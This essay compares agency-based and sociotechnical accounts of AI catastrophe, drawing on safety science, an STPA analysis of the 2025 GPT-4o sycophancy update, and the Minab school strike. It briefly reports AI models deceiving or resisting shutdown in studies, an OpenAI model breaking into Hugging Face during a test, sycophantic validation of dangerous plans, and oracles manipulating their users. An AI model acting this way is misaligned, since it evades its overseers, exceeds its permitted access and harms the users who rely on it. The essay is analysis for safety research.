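These objections seem right about what the theorem proves, but they do not establish how large the danger is. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce decent values is fairly thin. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no. A good answer to a hypothetical question does not show what a system will do during a task, such as the test in which the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

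A defender of Carlsmith could add that his argument needs only some deployed systems to seek power, not a wide range of agents. Experimental evidence supports a modest version of this claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) cites studies in which AI models behaved deceptively or resisted shutdown, though this is far from seeking control over humanity. Even if Thorstad were entirely right, that would not support the sociotechnical view, because doubts about agents are not evidence that ordinary reliance on AI can ruin a civilisation.

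### Building AI without goals

If agency is the main danger, one response is to build powerful AI without it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for taking "tool AI" seriously. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Tool AI therefore relies on its users as the safeguard. This works well for one driver, who can see the road, but less well when a million drivers get the same directions, because each can sensibly follow them and together they can block the road.

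In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They did not assume it would lack goals, so they looked at ways to confine it and shape its motives. They considered the people who receive its answers a weak point, because an oracle with goals could manipulate them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

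*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that doesn't form goals of its own. In this "Scientist AI", a world model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system could help human scientists, support research on safer advanced AI, and act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the risk of harm is too high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability toward explanation instead of open-ended agency.

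LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, published a formal safety case for the design in July 2026. The plain-language account is LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The case rests on two design choices:

- The training data keep claims apart from facts. If a company says that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains an open question.
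- Training never rewards the system's central component, the Predictor, for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. It therefore gets no direct push towards answers that steer people.

The main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R and C describe groups of possible Predictors that fall equally far short of the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and C is how many times larger training could make that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a Predictor is unlikely to produce by accident.

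So far this is mostly theory. The safety case gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm for doing so. At the end of July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

Both Scientist AI papers address the fact that people act on predictions, so that an election forecast, for example, can change the result. The 2025 proposal was to have the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence, and to withhold forecasts that would sway an election. But a traffic forecast that leaves out its own effect on drivers is of little use once every driver follows it.

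The 2026 design lets the Predictor account for the effects of its own answers. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail would make depositors withdraw their money and bring the bank down, while a forecast that it will survive would reassure them and keep the bank open. Either forecast would be accurate. Separate code would then choose between them, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The Predictor would not make the choice, but somebody has to write the criteria, and in a case like this they would be deciding whether the bank survived.

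The safety case does not cover misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agentic systems built around a Predictor. People are likely to build such agentic systems. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build planning systems because so many tasks benefit from planning, and LawZero is already researching agentic extensions.

The case also does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. An "honest" Predictor reports its best estimate, which can be wrong. If the available evidence about a common medicine were misleading, the Predictor could give a million people the same bad advice even with no hidden goal. The guardrail might well let the advice through, since it relies on the Predictor's own estimate of the harm. Oberman's model of an advice-only AI is about such dangers. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined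 with checks on the whole system around it.

The stronger claim, that there can be no catastrophe without agency, conflicts with the sociotechnical view. It implies that an AI that honestly answered questions could never do lasting damage to a civilisation, however many people relied on it. The weaker claim is compatible with the sociotechnical view, because someone can regard an AI that resists removal as the worse danger and still worry about dependence on one that does not. But they would have to explain why people would fail to notice and correct the harm when the AI was doing nothing to stop them.

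## The view from safety science that accidents arise from the whole system

An AI that doesn't resist correction can still go uncorrected if the people around it miss the problem, or see it and carry on. Safety science, which studies accidents in systems such as power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, has worked on this kind of failure for decades. Its theorists mostly agree that blaming a broken part or a careless operator leaves out most of the explanation. They disagree about whether anyone can prevent such accidents, and how.

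### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the valves on those pumps' lines shut. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure in the reactor, and stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light tracked the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position. Water drained out of the reactor while a water-level gauge read high, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

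The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, built a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) around two properties of risky systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, few substitutes and little time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

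Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, will have a serious accident sooner or later. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so a mistake in room bookings can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

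Perrow also doubted the usual remedies. Each extra safety device adds parts that can interact. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need drilled responses under central command, and he thought no organisation could manage both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, thought Perrow's view was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, among them US Navy aircraft carriers, where a young crew with high turnover lands jets on a moving deck. Authority on the carriers followed rank in quiet periods, but when the deck got busy it passed to whoever knew the job best, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. This looked like the mixture of central and local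 control that Perrow had ruled out.

Kroll and colleagues list several habits shared by what this school calls *high-reliability organisations*: staff treat small irregularities as warnings, managers value maintenance as well as novelty, people's duties overlap so that they check one another, and investigators try to improve the system instead of finding someone to punish. Kroll and colleagues add that overlapping duties create coordination problems, which is close to Perrow's complaint about safety devices.

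The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. It was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives, and safety measures had contributed to some of them. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could tell a technical fault from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost both at once, and the accident would have looked very much like an attack.

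Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained more of the record. He also found that military organisations often hid or played down their near misses because people feared blame. This is a problem for the high-reliability school, whose case depends on organisations learning from small failures.

Both theories are hard to disprove. If a plant runs safely for forty years, a follower of Perrow can say that an accident is still to come. Admirers of a high-reliability organisation that has a disaster can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. Counting near misses, as Sagan did, is a better test, but an optimist can take the same near misses as evidence that the safeguards worked.

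Perrow's two properties apply to software as well as power stations. Kroll and colleagues mention that a badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. When an update reaches every customer within hours, the system is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. A company can loosen the coupling by sending the update to a few customers first.

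### How organisations get closer to an accident

Perrow described what a system is like at one moment, whereas *Risk management in a dynamic society*, an influential 1997 paper by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describes how organisations change. Rasmussen pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, staff have more work than they can handle, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff save effort to avoid overload, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. That boundary is often unmarked, and if there are backup safeguards, crossing it usually has no visible effect, so people conclude that it was safe to do so.

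One of Rasmussen's cases was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision made some sense to the person who took it, but nobody could see their combined effect.

Kroll and colleagues point out that standard risk estimates can miss this drift. An engineer multiplies several small failure probabilities and gets a tiny number. But each probability assumes that staff maintain the part properly and follow even procedures that seem pointless, and people under pressure tend to neglect both.

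In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of why people don't notice that they are drifting. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals as early as 1981. They analysed it, judged it tolerable, and flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers came to expect it even though it departed from the design. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, most of NASA's managers were following the rules, so she rejected the popular story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

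Some engineers argued against launching in the cold but were overruled. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protected channels and real power over the decision, not just permission to dissent. Appointing a critic may do little. They cite experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had limited effect because the others could tell the dissent was insincere or treated it as a formality.

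Perrow and Vaughan disagree about how accidents typically happen. Perrow's typical accident is a surprise because nobody could have predicted how the faults would combine, while in Vaughan's the danger has been documented for years. Kroll and colleagues mostly side with Vaughan, but they also borrow Perrow's point that designers would have removed a failure if they had foreseen it. The two explanations call for different remedies: a simpler system with more slack if the main problem is surprise, or a change in who can stop the work if the problem is that people ignore warnings. An investigator has to find out which explanation applies, and in many accidents both will to some degree.

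The best-known model of how accidents happen is the "Swiss cheese" model of the British psychologist James Reason. It represents an organisation's safeguards as slices of cheese, with holes where a safeguard is weak. The next slice usually stops a danger that gets through a hole in one slice, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Kroll and colleagues object that the model assumes failures are random. To see why this matters, suppose that three checks each miss a given problem 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that on one day in ten everyone is in a rush and each check misses 55% of the time, while on other days each misses 5%. Each check still misses 10% on average, but all three now fail together about once in 60 cases, because the rush weakens every check at once.

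This objection applies more to how people use the picture than to Reason's own account. He traced many of the holes to earlier decisions by designers and senior managers, and such decisions can weaken several safeguards at once. But the picture does not show that common cause, so a manager who looks at it may well decide to add another safeguard.

### Leveson's account of safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argued that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. An example of these limits, or *safety constraints*, is that two aircraft must never come closer than a set distance. Safety engineers must work out who or what enforces each constraint, and whether they can.

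A controller can be a person, a piece of software, a manager or a regulator. It needs a way to act on the process, feedback about the result, and a *process model*, which is its picture of the state the process is in. A controller with a wrong picture will take wrong actions even if it otherwise does its job perfectly. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator works as its maker intended, but it measures air warmed by the radiator and so turns the heating off while the rest of the house is still cold.

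Organisations can also have a wrong picture of their risks. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would sharply reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded to this feedback by changing core assumptions in its risk model, and the bank did not reduce the risk. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

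Leveson's central distinction is between safety and *reliability*, which means that a part meets its specification. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws two conclusions from her work.

High reliability does not guarantee safety, because parts that work perfectly can still combine to cause an accident. Leveson often cites Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs probably gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and the software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Dobbe's example is facial recognition, which can become more accurate and still do great harm when used by people who want to persecute a group. This example is weaker because it requires bad intentions, so it fits the misuse model equally well.

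High reliability is also not necessary for safety. Dobbe points out that weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A lock that never opens without its key is reliable, but it could kill someone by trapping them in a fire.

Dobbe's position is closer than it sounds to that of Kroll and colleagues, who seem to contradict it by calling component testing "necessary" though insufficient. For example, an airline can plan around poor forecasts only because somebody has measured how poor they are.

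Dobbe uses the distinction to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, which defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. The report's definition of a system included models, filters and interfaces but not the user. According to Dobbe, a boundary this narrow rules out some useful remedies before anyone has considered them, such as training the users, changing the work procedure or banning a particular use.

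### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, turns Leveson's theory into a procedure. Leveson and John Thomas set it out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts:

1. define the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would rule those hazards out;
2. draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback comes back;
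3. look for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions that would create a hazard in some circumstances;
4. work out loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might fail to take effect.

In the third step, analysts check whether each action could be unsafe in any of four ways. It may be unsafe to take the action or not to take it. The action may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If it goes on for some time, it may stop too soon or last too long.

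### STPA applied to an update of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

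Nobody was misusing the model, and it had no plan of its own. OpenAI didn't use STPA in either of its accounts, but together they contain enough detail to apply it.

**Losses and hazards.** OpenAI's accounts do not report that anyone came to serious harm, but they name the areas of concern: mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Reasonable losses to guard against are therefore that a user dies or is injured, that a user's mental health gets worse, and that a user makes a ruinous decision about money, work or family. Two hazards could lead to any of these:

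- ChatGPT endorses a false belief or a dangerous plan while the user is relying on its judgement.
- A version of ChatGPT that does this is in wide use, and the people who could withdraw it do not know.

Both hazards existed during those days in April, whether or not a loss followed. The opposite of each hazard is a constraint on the whole system. ChatGPT must not endorse such beliefs and plans, and OpenAI must find out quickly if it does.

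The people at OpenAI who decide on releases are at the top of the control structure. They can approve an update, hold it back or withdraw it. They get feedback from automated tests, expert staff who talk to the model, and a trial with a small number of users.

The training team is below them and controls the model through *reward signals*, which are scores for the model's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the choice and weighting of the signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

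The model in turn influences users through its answers. Users send back ratings and further messages, but OpenAI gets no feedback from what they go on to do in the rest of their lives. If someone gives bad advice a thumbs-up, follows it and regrets it a month later, the rating stays positive.

Drawing the structure also shows that the ratings were used twice. The training team used them to shape the model, and they were used again in the trial, along with side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, to judge whether the model was good. If users tend to reward agreement, the training and the check on the training will err in the same direction for the same reason, so they are not independent layers of defence.

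**Unsafe control actions.** The table gives one example of each type, with a constraint that would prevent it.

| Type | In the GPT-4o update | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an action creates a hazard | The training team adds user ratings as a reward, which helps to weaken the main signal that had held sycophancy in check | The team must test all the changes together for sycophancy, not only one by one |
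| Not taking an action creates a hazard | The people who decide on releases do not require a test for sycophancy | No update goes out until it has passed one |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | They approve the launch before anyone has explained why some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" | An unexplained doubt from an expert tester holds the launch |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The trial ends before anyone can see how users' conversations change over time | The trial must follow the same users for weeks and measure more than whether they like the answers |

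The last row is partly guesswork, because OpenAI does not give the length of the trial. OpenAI does say that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

**Loss scenarios.** Suppose a man who has barely slept for a week tells ChatGPT that he is going to sell his house to fund an invention. ChatGPT calls the plan visionary. He gives the answer a thumbs-up, so training makes similar answers more likely, and if the model were on trial, the same click would count in favour of launching it. Everyone at OpenAI could do their job as specified and the man could still lose his house, because their process model equates an answer that users like with one that is good for them.

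Small trials also miss rare harms. If one user in 100,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 10,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. Among 500 million users, about 5,000 would be seriously harmed.

In another scenario, a correct decision takes effect too slowly. On the Monday, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, but it needed another day to do so safely. The constraint for this scenario is a limit on how long a withdrawal may take.

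OpenAI arrived at several of these constraints without using STPA. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad model behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would offer early versions to volunteers. Before April, the tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which fits the misuse model. However, OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

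The company's remedies look weakest at supplying the missing feedback. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is a better measure than a click. But the man with the invention might stay satisfied until the money ran out. To close the gap, OpenAI would need evidence from some other source, such as clinicians who review conversations with the users' permission.

Hindsight makes this analysis easier, but OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the launch. An analyst who drew the control structure in March 2025 could have seen that the ratings were used in both the training and the trial, and asked what would happen if users preferred flattery.

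A more serious limitation is that STPA gives no probabilities. The formula for misuse, though flawed, lets an official compare one danger with another, whereas STPA produces a list of things that could go wrong but no order in which to fix them. The list also depends on where the analysts set the system's boundary. An analysis that covered only the model's answers would not have found the missing feedback from users' lives.

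### Two lessons that organisations keep failing to learn

Kroll and colleagues identify six "unlearned lessons" that recur in disasters and, they argue, in the AI industry. Two concern haste and blame.

Kroll and colleagues call one pattern "permanent rush cultures", in which people make up time on a late project by cutting into the safety margin. No submarine certified under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's quality programme for submarine hulls, has ever sunk. The USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, although the cause of the sinking is still disputed. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a planned test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories with quotas to meet, and the late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state when they took over.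 Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in talk of an "AI race", and in companies that ship test versions which other people then treat as infrastructure.

They call the other lesson "kick the can". Designers leave a hard decision to the person using the machine, and that person gets the blame when it goes wrong. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame and protect the system behind them, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose concentration and lose track of what is happening, so even conscientious people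 make poor backups.

The same could happen to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends two drugs that are dangerous together and the nurse misses it, the hospital may well blame the nurse. Dobbe makes a related point about the phrase "unintended harm". A layperson using an AI may have no way to spot a fault in it, but once developers know that such faults occur, they can foresee the harm and are responsible for preventing it.

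If this argument is taken so far that responsibility always belongs to the whole system, a negligent person or company can escape blame. Kroll and colleagues try to avoid this by praising organisations that give many people the duty to watch for danger but make it clear who answers for each decision.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Accounts of a recent disaster describe both haste and a dispute over responsibility. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military still listed it as a military site.

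The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. They described an accumulation of smaller decisions instead of one catastrophic error:

- Satellite images had shown walls and entrances separating the school from the base since about 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
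- The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Software called the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.
- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. The officials could not explain why.
- Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

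Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blame the analysts who compiled the target lists and missed public information about the school. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

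These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the officials are right, Maven may have met its specification. The problem would then be what Leveson calls a wrong process model, because some users believed that the software was checking for stale intelligence, while its maker, Palantir, says it was never meant to do so. The users and the company could each assume that someone else was doing the check. The Los Angeles Times reports that, since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it.

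It is much less clear that the outcome would have been different without AI. The faulty record was years old, and a slower, manual process might have missed the error too. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, with little or no AI involved. But people who have hours to check a target list have more chances to notice a football pitch than people who have minutes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

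The official findings that could settle some of this were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). By October officials were calling the report nearly complete, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

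A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. It concluded that they had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The mission also judged that the school was the intended point of impact, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

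The mission's finding is a reason not to rely on systems explanations alone. An old database, a rushed schedule and a misunderstanding about software can explain how the school stayed on the list, but they do not excuse a commander who knew the risk and ordered the strike anyway. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot tell how much confusion and recklessness each contributed to the disaster, and other armed forces that buy similar software cannot learn from what happened.

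## The view that harm can build up across society with no one in charge

Since 2019 several researchers have argued that AI could do grave damage across a whole society through the combined effect of many separate decisions, even if each decision looked sensible to the person who made it. Nobody runs a whole society, whereas most of the accidents that safety scientists study happened inside an organisation, such as a navy or a power company, where an investigator can find out who controlled what.

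### Structure, as well as accidents and misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI dangers into misuse and accidents, where an accident means a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, although earlier steps may matter more. Some historians think railways helped start the First World War and make it so large, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Others dispute this, but if it is true, the railways contributed to great harm while working as their builders intended.

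*Structural risk* is risk that arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations among actors, even if no single actor is at fault. One sign of it is that the danger would have been much the same if one person or company had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

AI can add to the pressures that lead people to cause harm. If it helped one country to track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so might strike first in a crisis even if it wanted only to defend itself. Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. Before an Uber self-driving car hit a woman in 2018, it detected her early enough for an emergency stop, though its software did not recognise what she was. But engineers had switched off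 the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

The crash involved poor judgement as well as bad incentives, so it does not fit neatly into one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives were better, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The correction is sensible, but it makes the idea less distinctive, because incentives contribute to almost every disaster. Anyone who thinks AI could damage a civilisation without malice still has to explain which incentives would cause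 the damage, and how.

### Processes that outlast the people in them

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which carries on in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. If a general resigns in protest, another takes over and the war continues.

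Competition can push an industry to automate even when some managers refuse on principle. Suppose that 30 of 100 equally large firms refuse to automate, and that each year half of their remaining customers leave for cheaper, automated rivals. After five years the 30 firms hold about 1% of the market instead of 30%. Their refusal has slowed the industry's automation but not prevented it. The example assumes that customers care only about price and that no law intervenes, so a change in the law might stop the process even if a change of managers would not.

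Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story in *TASRA* about where such competition might lead. Companies adopt software that helps managers and then replaces them. Fully automated companies work faster and prefer to trade with one another, and firms that keep human staff go out of business. At first most people benefit, because goods get cheaper and many of those who lose their jobs receive generous payoffs. Eventually the automated companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. This "production web" no longer depends on human workers or customers, so it has no commercial reason to protect them. It uses up farmland and drinking water, but people rely on it so heavily that shutting it down could cause a famine.

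One objection to the production web story is that companies have owners. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, the profits would still benefit people, however quickly the machines traded. The objection doesn't hold in the story because the AI systems have the wrong goals. They learned their objectives by imitating human business leaders, and company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. The story therefore shows how a catastrophe could happen without a villain or a single rogue AI, but it still depends on AI systems that pursue objectives.

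### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell also offer a decision tree for classifying any harm that AI does to a whole society. Using it means answering up to five questions about the people who created the technology. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The production web |
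| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks and people start using it |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and makes them distrust one another |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company ignores its staff's warnings because the harmful product is profitable |
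| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | A terrorist group builds an AI to cause harm |

If all five answers are "yes", the harm is the sixth type, state weaponisation. Only the last two types involve intent to harm.

The "flash crash" of 2010 was a small case of the first type. Trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People intervened afterwards and reversed the damage.

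An invented example of the second type is closer to the harm that ordinary reliance on AI could cause. A chatbot gives advice about stress, and in a six-month trial users say that it helps and almost never regret using it. A free version then spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. One person who heard this might briefly think about resigning, but now whole groups of friends hear it at once and encourage one another to leave their jobs or colleges. Unemployment rises and education suffers. The trial could not have revealed this because it did not recruit groups of friends.

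Critch and Russell suggest that an AI should become more cautious as more copies of it run, because many copies acting the same way can cause harm that one would not, just as a route that suits one driver can jam when a million take it.

The tree is harder to apply to real cases because it depends on what people knew. The flattering update to ChatGPT was "worse than expected" if OpenAI had not foreseen a substantial risk, but closer to wilful indifference if its earlier discussions of sycophancy had made the risk clear. The questions also cover only creators, yet with the biased hospital software, the hospital's decision to allocate care by predicted cost mattered as much as anything the manufacturer did.

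### How smaller harms could add up to a collapse

Researchers have usually treated harms such as discrimination and misinformation as separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects, as in the paperclip-maximizer thought experiment. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

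Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to divide the process into four stages:

1. Perturbation: something goes wrong in one place, such as a fault in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the trouble spreads through connections, for instance to other programs that use the model's output.
3. Cascade: the effects amplify one another, as later systems build on the error or feed it back to its source.
4. Transition: society crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters.

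A cascade can be hard to tell apart from failures that happen at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several services may fail together because they share a weakness, without any of them affecting the others. If ten hospitals use the same faulty software, separating their computer networks will not help, but using different software might.

The hypothesis also depends on how fast societies repair damage. Suppose a country can at first survive a shock of up to size 100. Each year, AI-related harms reduce this capacity by 5 and repairs restore 3. After 40 years the capacity is down to 20, and a shock of 25, which would once have been a minor problem, can make the country collapse. If repairs restored 5 a year, the same harms would never add up. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries but does not estimate either rate. Critics of such scenarios, including Jedlička,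 doubt that repairs would fall so far behind.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

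Much of the harm Kasirzadeh describes depends on people who intend it. Someone makes the propaganda, breaks into the devices and engineers the pathogens, and Kasirzadeh calls the attack on the power grids "orchestrated". Governments choose to spy on their citizens, whether or not they mean harm by it. The economic harm depends least on malice. Companies automate faster than workers can adapt, and trading programs amplify one another's mistakes, but rival blocs also wage economic warfare.

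Someone could write a version without malicious actors, in which a faulty software update cuts the power to a society already weakened by unemployment and dependence on AI. That version would test the sociotechnical view better, but the writer would have to show that the society was fragile enough to collapse.

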